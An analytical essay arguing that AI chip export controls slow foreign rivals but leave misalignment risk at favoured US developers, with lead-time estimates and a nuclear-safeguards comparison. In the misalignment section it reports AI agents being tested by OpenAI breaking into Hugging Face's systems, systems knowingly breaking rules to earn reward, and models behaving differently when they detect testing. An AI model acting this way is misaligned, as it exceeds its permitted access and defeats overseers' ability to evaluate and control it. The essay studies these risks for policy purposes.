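# Why control of AI chips limits proliferation but not misalignment at leading developers

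## The argument and the background it needs

Advanced AI chips are the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Only a handful of firms can make them, nearly all in the United States or in countries friendly to it, and since October 2022 the American government has used that position to keep the best chips out of China. Many people who worry about AI find this encouraging. Building advanced AI takes a great many chips, and a few governments can decide who gets them, so it seems to them that governments could manage AI as well as they managed nuclear weapons, and perhaps better.

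One objection to this optimism is that even if governments can keep chips from whomever they like, they only control who builds the most capable AI. That does nothing to prevent misalignment at the companies they choose to supply, and if the AI goes badly wrong there, it helps little that nobody else had the chips.

### The chips and the export controls

The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and sends the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) for manufacture. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. It relies on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines for the finest circuits. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it running. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea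 and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.

Each of these stages is a chokepoint, meaning it has so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny the product to everyone else. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against governing AI through chips, but the essay still describes TSMC, ASML and Nvidia as each dominating its stage.

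In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export AI chips above a certain performance, and the equipment to make them, to China. It widened the rules a year later and extended them to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, adopted their own restrictions in 2023.

Since then, Washington has partly changed direction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a repeated loosening of the American controls, such as the decision to let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions. The paper takes this as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. So as of late 2026, Chinese developers face conditions and rationing instead of something closer to a ban. Export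 rules don't apply to American developers buying chips at home.

### What the optimists argue

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through chips. It starts with the three technical inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and compute (the processing power that chips supply). Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share. Compute differs in four respects. It is detectable, because a large training run takes thousands of chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. It is quantifiable, so an inspector can count it. And its supply chain is extremely concentrated and cannot expand quickly when demand rises.

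Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could let a government see who is developing advanced AI, steer compute towards some developers and projects and away from others, and enforce rules against reckless work. They also warn that governing compute is only part of governing AI, and that doing it badly could damage privacy or concentrate power.

A bolder version of the argument compares chips with uranium. Many countries have uranium, and several learned to enrich it on their own, whereas only one company sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the world kept the number of nuclear powers low with weaker control over uranium, it should be able to limit the spread of advanced AI at least as well by controlling chips.

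AI Frontiers rejects the comparison. It argues that AI has no input that can be withheld as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium, since smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of the chips a country already has. These doubts are serious, but they all concern how well chip control keeps advanced AI from spreading. The objection examined here is that even if chip control did this perfectly, it would not limit misalignment at the leading developers.

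### Proliferation and misalignment

Proliferation is the spread of the ability to build or run advanced AI to more states, firms or groups. For example, with the smuggled Nvidia chips, a developer in China that could not lawfully buy them can train models it could not have trained before. People worry about proliferation mainly because of what the newcomers might do on purpose.

Misalignment is a different problem from proliferation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a system as aligned with its users or designers if and only if it acts as they intend. A misaligned system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers did not intend.

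In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, each published a report on the incident in August. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as part of their evidence that AI systems already knowingly break the rules that constrain them when doing so could earn a reward.

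OpenAI is one of the leading developers, the few firms that train the most capable models. It is also a favoured developer, meaning that the controls restrict its foreign rivals' access to chips but not its own. Perfect enforcement of every export rule since 2022 would not have changed what its agents did that July.

### The objection, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

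1. Chip control determines who has compute.
2. Chip control leaves the favoured developers supplied.
3. Misalignment arises from the way developers train and use their systems.
4. So the risk of misalignment at the favoured developers remains.

Anyone who thinks the chokepoints work already accepts the first premise. Those who think chips get past them have even less reason to expect the chokepoints to provide protection.

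The second describes a policy, and the policy's supporters describe it the same way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage in powerful AI. The coalition would secure its own supply chain and scale up quickly while "blocking or delaying adversaries' access to key resources like chips and semiconductor equipment" (quoted in Tegmark 2024, *The Hopium Wars*). The plan therefore calls for plentiful chips at home as well as scarcity abroad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly say that a state in a race has two priorities, to avoid anything that slows its own AI development and to slow that of its competitors. Denying chips to rivals fits these priorities, but cutting the supply to its own companies would conflict with the first.

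The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways misalignment can arise. If a developer specifies an objective badly, the system may pursue it as written rather than as intended. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by earning rewards, but the reward only approximates what people want, and capable systems often find unforeseen ways to earn it. Even a system that behaves well throughout training may do so for many different reasons, some of which would lead it to behave quite differently once circumstances changed. Testing doesn't settle whether a system is aligned, because the most advanced models can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

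There is no foreign rival anywhere in this list. A developer with a worldwide monopoly on chips could run into every item on it.

The premise leaves open how large the risk is. Rendall and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. They also quote a review from the same year by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that it was hard to justify extreme confidence either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential threat or that it poses none. The survey and the review both predate the incidents of 2026, and a survey of opinion is weak evidence about a technology that does not exist yet. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible can accept all four steps of the argument without being worried by them. The objection matters to those who take misalignment seriously and had hoped that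 controlling the chip supply would prevent it.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Misalignment has its source in training and use, but the distribution of chips could still influence how developers train and use their systems. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates this with a numerical example. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability at nearly every cognitive task, and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 percent. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds one. It considers that as disastrous as losing control of its own system, whether China loses control or keeps it and gains a decisive military advantage. A state that cares above all about its own survival will go ahead, because building carries a 10 percent risk of disaster and holding back carries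 a 20 percent risk.

Suppose an effective export control is added to the example and the Chinese figure falls to 5 percent. The American figure stays at 10 percent because it depends on how American developers train their systems, which is the point of the objection. But the American figure is now the higher of the two, so the same coldly calculating state would do better to wait. Chip control would then have reduced the danger at home indirectly, by removing a reason for running the risk. The four premises don't establish whether real governments and companies wait when their advantage allows it. They do establish that chip control has no direct effect on misalignment at the developers it favours, so any benefit depends on somebody deciding to use the advantage for safety.

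### A weak form and a strong form

People who say that chip control "does nothing about misalignment" may mean either of two things.

- **Weak form:** chip controls, as governments use them today, do not address misalignment at the leading developers.
- **Strong form:** chip control could not address it, however governments used it.

The weak and strong forms of the argument differ in how widely the second premise must hold. In the weak form, it only has to be true of present policy, and it is, because American export rules apply to what is sent to other countries and don't limit what a developer in California may train. The strong form requires the premise to be true of every possible policy, so that no government or group of governments could ever use the chip supply to constrain the developers it now favours.

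Put like that, the strong form looks doubtful, because controls on chips could apply to domestic developers as well as foreign ones. The mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues discuss include physical limits on how many chips can work together, a requirement that several parties consent before a risky training run can start, and measures that change the overall pace of AI progress. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these, if any, would be desirable.

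Two considerations might support part of the strong form. One is that withholding chips cannot make a system aligned. It can prevent or delay training, but it does not change what a system pursues once trained. This matters to anyone who eventually wants to build advanced AI safely, but it does not show that chip control cannot reduce the risk, because a system that is never trained cannot escape human control.

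The other concern is that chip control may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will probably let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. If so, even a control that bound everyone would eventually stop working. That is a more worrying point, but it leaves open how much good chip control could do first. A ten-year delay would give people ten more years even if nobody learned to align AI, and it might achieve much more if they made real progress on alignment.

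Most replies to the objection deny only the strong form. Proposals for an international halt backed by chip monitoring, or for domestic limits on the largest training runs, would use the chokepoints differently, so their supporters need not claim that export controls on China are already enough. The only direct challenge to the weak form is the claim that present controls help by creating a lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of another. Aschenbrenner (2024) takes this view in *The Free World Must Prevail* and holds that every month of lead will matter for safety.

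### Who makes the argument

Most of the texts behind the objection are arguments against racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Chips appear in them as one part of the race.

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, comes closest to the objection as stated here, because the strategy he attacks explicitly includes denying access to chips. He calls this strategy, which Amodei named an "entente", a suicide race. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose massively if either one wins. Tegmark thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to align or control it. On that view, a chip embargo that guarantees an American victory affects where the disaster starts but does not prevent it.

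He is more confident in the crucial claim than his evidence warrants. He appeals to what he has seen of the field since his group took up AI safety in 2017, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. If a company claims to have such a plan but to be keeping it from competitors, he answers that it has good reason to share the plan, because if it lost the race it would much prefer the winner's system to be under control. These arguments give good reason to doubt that the problem had been solved when he wrote, in October 2024, but they fall well short of showing that developers cannot solve it in time.

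One reader who commented on Tegmark's essay identified the real disagreement, which is whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. A dictator can use AI to rule forever only if humans keep control of the AI and the wrong people hold that control. So the probability of that outcome is the probability that humans keep control, multiplied by the probability of authoritarian rule given that they do. Denying chips to an authoritarian state directly affects the second factor and leaves the first unchanged. Someone who thinks control is the easy part can therefore fully accept the weak form of the objection and still support the export controls, for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

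Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion without Tegmark's pessimism about alignment. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and argue from the belief of racing advocates that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If that is right, a state that lost control of its system would have lost control of something able to defeat the armed forces of great powers. Losing control would also be more likely, because an advantage that large probably requires capabilities to improve much faster than rivals can match, and methods of control that worked on one system may not work on a far more capable one that arrives soon afterwards. A race also draws resources away from research on control. Because the argument depends on the advocates' premise, it has little to offer anyone who expects AI to improve gradually and spread widely,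 but it is hard to answer for those who want to deny China chips because they expect a decisive advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in no actor's interest, expressly including the likely winner's. They use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which each developer has a capability frontier (the level of AI it has built or deployed so far) and a safety range (the level it could build or deploy safely). A developer is safe as long as its frontier stays inside its safety range. If the frontier is about to leave that range, the developer has to be able to stop. Much safety research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, is of little use to a developer that cannot act on a bad result. A government can deny chips to a competitor without changing the favoured developer's frontier or safety range. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote the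 2026 paper on the triple risk of a race, with a third author, so that paper extends their case and shouldn't count as independent support for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the starkest version of the objection in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction, even if the developers favoured by chip controls built it. If they are right, a policy that only affects who builds it first makes no important difference.

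Yet they want tighter control of chips than any export rule imposes. The September 2025 podcast by Bateman and Soares (2025) discusses Soares's argument that the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop superintelligence. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. According to *Article V Chip Consolidation*, the site's explanation of one of the treaty's articles, large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, but the domestic government and an international agency would monitor them to ensure they did only non-AI work or permitted AI work, such as running old models. Katzke and Futerman also count controls on compute among the tools of international cooperation.

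Yudkowsky and Soares accept the weak form of the objection but reject the strong one. They object to chip controls that exempt the leading developers. Under their proposed treaty, an American developer's data centres would face the same monitoring as a Chinese developer's.

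## How denying chips creates a lead

Aschenbrenner claims that every month of lead will matter for safety. He assumes that export controls produce months of lead, and they probably do. The usual estimates are that a chip shortage alone would put Chinese developers about a year behind, and that copying from American models recovers about half of that. The evidence for these estimates is thin, though, and some analysts doubt that the controls work at all.

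### From a refused sale to a later model

A developer needs chips to run experiments that show which methods work, to train the model, and to answer customers' queries. Training also takes more computing power than it used to. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A developer that can't buy enough chips therefore has to train on a smaller scale, run fewer experiments or turn customers away.

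Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, though Epoch labels this figure speculative. It estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴, about a sixteenth as many, to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, GPT-5 scored 150 and Kimi K2 Thinking 145.

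But Kimi K2 Thinking also beat GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of March 2023, by 19 points, with about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. In the 32 months between the two models, developers had learned to get far more capability from each computing operation. So denying a developer chips delays its progress, but it can still expect to reach a given capability eventually, once methods have improved enough and its own stock of chips has grown.

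### Converting compute into months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top American labs' advantage in AI compute should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months over Chinese labs. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, IFP based this estimate on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. The American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, reports the same two figures.

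A simple formula reproduces the conversion. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the previous step took, so what matters is how many times the follower would have to double its compute to match the leader's. If R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and T is the number of months that one doubling is worth, then

lead = T × log₂(R)

An R of 16 is four doublings, so a 13-month lead makes T equal to 13 ÷ 4, or 3.25 months. If the leader gave up half its compute, R would fall to 8, which is three doublings, and the lead would shrink by about 3.25 months to 9.75. Halving the follower's compute would lengthen the lead by the same amount. These results and the other values in this table are arithmetic on IFP's two figures.

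| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Doublings | Lead in months if T = 3.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 9.75 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 13 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 18.3 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 21.6 |

The formula holds if both sides' effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, doubles every T months. The follower then always has the effective compute that the leader had T × log₂(R) months earlier. With T at 3.25 months, effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year. If progress slowed, each doubling would take longer, and the same ratio of chips would give a longer lead.

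Nobody knows the rate of progress well. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute a follower needs to match an existing capability may fall sixtyfold each year. One commenter thinks the post's method overestimates the rate but that threefold is too low. A follower that started with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and never added chips would match the leader's present model in about eight months at the sixtyfold rate and in about two and a half years at the threefold rate.

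The conversion also assumes that both sides use their chips equally well and split them between research and customers in similar proportions. It assumes that the ratio holds steady for a long time, because a leader that lost half its chips would still have the models it had already trained. And it assumes that the follower copies nothing from the leader, which is plainly false.

### What copying wins back

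The most discussed form of copying is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can choose its prompts to pick up particular skills, according to CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank. The leader has no stronger model to learn from, so it has to rely on reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute. A follower can instead train on the solutions that the leader's model found.

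IFP estimates that distillation gains Chinese labs about 6.5 months, half of the 13 months. In the formula, 6.5 months is two doublings, or a factor of four, which agrees with 80,000 Hours' claim that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

ChinaTalk says that IFP based its estimate partly on experiments that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, ran with its R1 model. Hindustan Times describes one such experiment, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. This large gain is weak evidence about the frontier because the trained model was small, the examples came from the same company's model, and mathematics is unusually easy to check. It's hard to know how much a model would gain across everything people use AI for if it were nearly as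 large as the model it learned from.

Critics think the estimate is wrong in both directions. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new model an easy start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan similarly told a US House committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain how Chinese labs came to build world-class models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examines the campaigns by three Chinese developers that Anthropic detected and judges their impact very mixed, but notes that nobody knows how much other use went untracked.

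ChinaTalk, however, suspects that copying as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it. A lab that waits a few months can buy training data and practice tasks for far less than the leaders paid, and can read about methods the leaders have already shown to work. In an example from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

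Chip denial also affects how much a follower gains from distillation. According to a 2026 IFP report, a Chinese model gains less when it is small relative to the American model it learns from. So a fixed 6.5-month allowance for distillation can't be right for every ratio. At a ratio of four, subtracting it would leave no gap, but a follower that had caught up would have no stronger model to distil.

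### The measured lag

Epoch AI measures the gap between US and Chinese models from benchmark scores instead of predicting it from chips. Since 2023, every model at the top of its index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

Such a figure usually gives the time since the frontier first reached the laggard's present score, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The time the laggard will need to reach today's frontier has to be forecast, and it can be quite different. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include most of the best Chinese ones, have been four months behind on average since January 2026, with a gap of 8 index points, according to Epoch AI. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI reports elsewhere.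 At that pace, it takes almost seven months to gain 8 points.

Individual scores are also noisy. Epoch's confidence interval for a Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in July 2025 runs from about 142 to 148. The width of that interval equals more than five months of frontier progress, so the uncertainty about one model is nearly as large as the lag. The average lag over several years is more reliable than any claim that China has just caught up or fallen behind.

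The predicted lead of 6.5 months (13 months minus 6.5 for copying) is close to Epoch's measured average of seven. But Epoch dates models by their public release, and American labs often keep their best models to themselves for months, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead. If the true lag is nine months and copying is worth at least 6.5, then chips and everything else must account for at least 15.5 months rather than 13.

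IFP's own 2026 report gives different numbers, putting the American compute advantage over China at about 10 times and the lead at about eight months. It also cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months. A fifteen-month lead from a tenfold advantage works out to about 4.5 months per doubling. The tenfold figure compares countries and the sixteenfold figure compares labs, so the two sets of numbers don't strictly contradict each other, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate of T much more precise than three to five months per doubling.

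The compute ratio would be much larger without leaks. According to IFP, the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has access to only ten times as much, because China also gets compute through approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese front companies, and rentals abroad. With T at 3.25, these leaks shorten the lead by 7.5 to 11 months.

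### Whether the controls work

The best American model has a real but modest lead over the best Chinese one in Arena scores, which come from people who compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Many reports describe the gap as nearly closed. The Next Web (2026) relays a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that the two models differ by only 2.7 percent, and the ranking it cites gives them scores of 1,503 and 1,464. The 2.7 percent appears to be the 39-point difference divided by the lower score. That percentage is not meaningful, because adding a thousand points to every model's score would shrink it without changing how the models compare. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means that people prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. It does not show how many months the gap would take to close.

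Rankings also change quickly. The Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek conceded its V4 model trailed the frontier by about three to six months.

A better argument against the controls is that China could match the leading developers by putting enough chips in one laboratory, even if it has far fewer nationally. Barath Harithas makes this argument in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI processors and China 4.6 million, not counting smuggled ones. China could still assemble clusters of 100,000, he argued, as large as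 those used for the biggest American training runs at the time, and possibly keep pace as those grew to several hundred thousand.

Pooling would shorten the lead but not eliminate it. If each side had five equal labs, and each American lab had 16 times the compute of each Chinese one, merging China's five would cut the ratio between the merged lab and any single American lab to 3.2, and the lead from 13 months to about 5.5. Hindustan Times reports that individual American technology giants have a larger number of advanced chips than all of their Chinese competitors combined. A Chinese lab that matched the largest training run would also be short of chips for the experiments that come before it. Harithas himself expects the patchwork approach to fail in the long run, because by 2030 a single frontier model may require millions of chips.

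Chinese engineers have been inventive with scarce chips. DeepSeek claimed to have trained a model for $6 million when American companies were spending tens of millions, and Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, describes Chinese firms as leaner than their American rivals. Some argue that scarcity helps China by forcing this efficiency, but new methods would narrow the gap only if they stayed in China, and ChinaTalk points out that they spread to American labs as well. When both sides adopt a method, both get more from their chips and the ratio between them stays the same. Labs with more compute can also test more ideas, so they probably find at least as many good ones.

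More direct evidence that the shortage hurts comes from Asia Society, which reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 percent of their earlier daily level because demand had overwhelmed its servers. It also reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, spends 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC to make its most advanced chips and gets about a third as many usable chips from each batch. The sign-up cap shows that Zhipu struggled to serve its customers, but it doesn't show whether the company also struggled to build a better model.

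The closest thing to an experiment on how chips affect the lead came when Washington tightened its rules on renting them to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu has postponed releases as a result, and that the gap between Chinese and American models, now three to six months, could grow to as many as nine. But American developers were cracking down on distillation at the same time. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect from it by 90 to 99 percent. If Chinese models do fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

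Export controls don't account for all of the compute gap, either. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so they would probably buy fewer chips even without the controls. And when Washington approved sales of the H200, Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying it, to protect the country's own chip industry. The controls probably do create a lead, but the 13 months reflect the whole difference in compute, so not all of them should be attributed to the controls.

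### What changes at the leading developer

Chips that China can't buy go to other buyers, most of them American, according to 80,000 Hours. American companies are short of compute too. Suppose the leader has 16 units of compute and the follower has one, and a new rule moves half of the follower's unit to the leader. The ratio rises from 16 to 33, and the lead grows from 13 months to more than 16. The leader's own compute rises by 3 percent, which, at the same rate of conversion between compute and time, brings its next model forward by about four days.

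Chip denial widens the gap between the two developers almost entirely by slowing the follower. The leader reaches each new capability on nearly the same date as before, or slightly earlier. It can still use the same training methods and do the same amount of testing. It can also still use a new model internally before anyone outside the company has examined it, and choose when to release the model.

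## Where the hazard lies in nuclear weapons and in AI

Critics of the nuclear comparison often argue that plutonium and enriched uranium were themselves the hazard, so keeping them from a country kept the danger away too. They say an AI chip is harmless, and that the danger comes from what a developer trains on it.

A country cannot make a nuclear explosive without fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium). But controls on this material did little to reduce the danger from countries that already had bombs, and some of those countries came alarmingly close to disaster. Other measures had to address that danger. The nuclear and AI cases are therefore more alike than the contrast between them suggests, and the similarity is less reassuring for optimists about chip control than they might expect.

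### What a bomb needs

A nuclear weapon explodes through a chain reaction that only certain isotopes of uranium and plutonium can sustain, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Isotopes are forms of an element whose atoms differ in weight. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the useful isotope. Enrichment raises that share by separating isotopes that behave almost identically. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls enrichment the main barrier to making uranium for weapons. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3.5–5 percent. Highly enriched uranium starts at 20 percent, and weapons usually contain about 90 percent. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a state extracts it from the used fuel by a chemical process called reprocessing.

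Building the rest of a bomb is easier than obtaining the fissile material, at least for a state with good engineers. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first conducting a nuclear test of the design. But a country that knows how to design a bomb still can't build one without the material. Sastry and colleagues cite historical research which found that access to design information was often not enough for proliferation. Fissile material is therefore necessary for a bomb and, for a capable state, close to sufficient.

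### What safeguards count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections, measurements and records, together called safeguards, to check that states keep their promises about nuclear material. Safeguards rely on a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of metal at 90 percent enrichment.

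The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into metal components for a bomb.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | the same | 1–3 weeks |
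| The same materials in irradiated fuel | the same | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times are based on the assumption that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the other parts of the bomb. The IAEA bases its inspection criteria on a similarly cautious assumption, that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. Inspectors using those criteria need to find out whether a significant quantity has gone missing, and to do so quickly if the material is close to usable, but they don't need to judge how good a country's engineers are.

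Iran shows how much the danger of nuclear weapons depends on fissile material. In June 2026, a year after Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA was still urging the government to say what had happened to its enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026). Bombing an enrichment plant stops it from producing more, but uranium already enriched could still be used in a weapon.

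The thresholds are disputed. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake the figure for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted that number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which would be hard for an agency that is chronically short of money. An analysis from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center repeats an earlier proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, to 1 kg for plutonium. If the critics are right, a state could divert enough for a bomb while staying below the quantity that inspectors are trying to detect. But everyone in this dispute agrees that inspectors should count kilograms of fissile material.

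### The states that kept their bombs

The first serious plans for controlling atomic energy would have bound every country, including the United States. In March 1946 a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer completed the Acheson–Lilienthal report for the American government. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations that June. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), countries would have surrendered the technology to an international organisation, which would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities.

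The United States proposed a system of material control and offered to give up its own bombs, but only after the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Hatz cites an analysis concluding that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another study in her review also blames growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. These reasons are political, and none of them concerns whether uranium can be controlled.

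The agreement that succeeded, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), was more modest. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and it requires every other member to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such obligation, but they promise not to help other countries get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

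The five weapon states have voluntarily accepted some safeguards. Each gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the agency selects some to inspect. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that the material in the selected facilities had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn from safeguards as the agreements allow. A weapon state can thus withdraw material without breaking its agreement, which would defeat the purpose of safeguards in a country that isn't supposed to have bombs.

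The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) shows that this arrangement leaves out most of the world's weapon-usable material. At the start of 2025 the world had about 1,810 tonnes, of which about 1,240 were in weapons or available for them. Only about 173 tonnes, a little under a tenth, were under international safeguards or monitoring of any kind, and that includes 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that the United States has a right to monitor but probably doesn't inspect.

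Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, all of it under safeguards and most of it stored in Britain and France. That is more than 5,500 significant quantities, yet Japan has no nuclear weapons. So even in the nuclear case, the hazard depends on who holds the material and what they do with it, as well as on the material itself.

Export controls on chips divide the world much as the nuclear treaty does. Under the treaty, the favoured states promise to hold disarmament talks, while the chip controls require nothing comparable from the favoured developers. But that promise has produced little lately. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed outcome in May 2026, for the third time in a row. All nine nuclear-armed states are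 modernising their arsenals.

### Accidents, false alarms and what was done about them

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. The parachute on one of them opened, and the bomb went through most of the steps it would have in an attack. A government weapons-safety engineer who reviewed the accident eight years later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

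In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the satellite sensors.

It is hard to say how close either incident came to catastrophe. Soviet leaders might well have waited for confirmation from ground radar before firing. But material accounting would not have reduced the risk in either case, even if both countries had known where every gram of their plutonium was.

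Reducing those risks took several other kinds of work. To prevent theft and unauthorised use, the United States began fitting weapons in the early 1960s with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from arming them. According to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), the United States also shared this technology with the Soviet Union. To prevent accidents, designers added switches that close only under the conditions of a real flight to a target, and arranged the conventional explosives so that a fire or a crash would be very unlikely to produce a nuclear yield. In 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland, the US Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air. To guard against false alarms, governments required more than one person to carry out a launch, compared satellite warnings with radar, and set up a direct line between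 Washington and Moscow.

Arms limits addressed the size of the arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement. According to SIPRI, its expiry also ended the official data it had supplied on both countries' deployments. In January 2026, between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were still on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The weapon states have therefore reduced the danger from their own weapons but not removed it.

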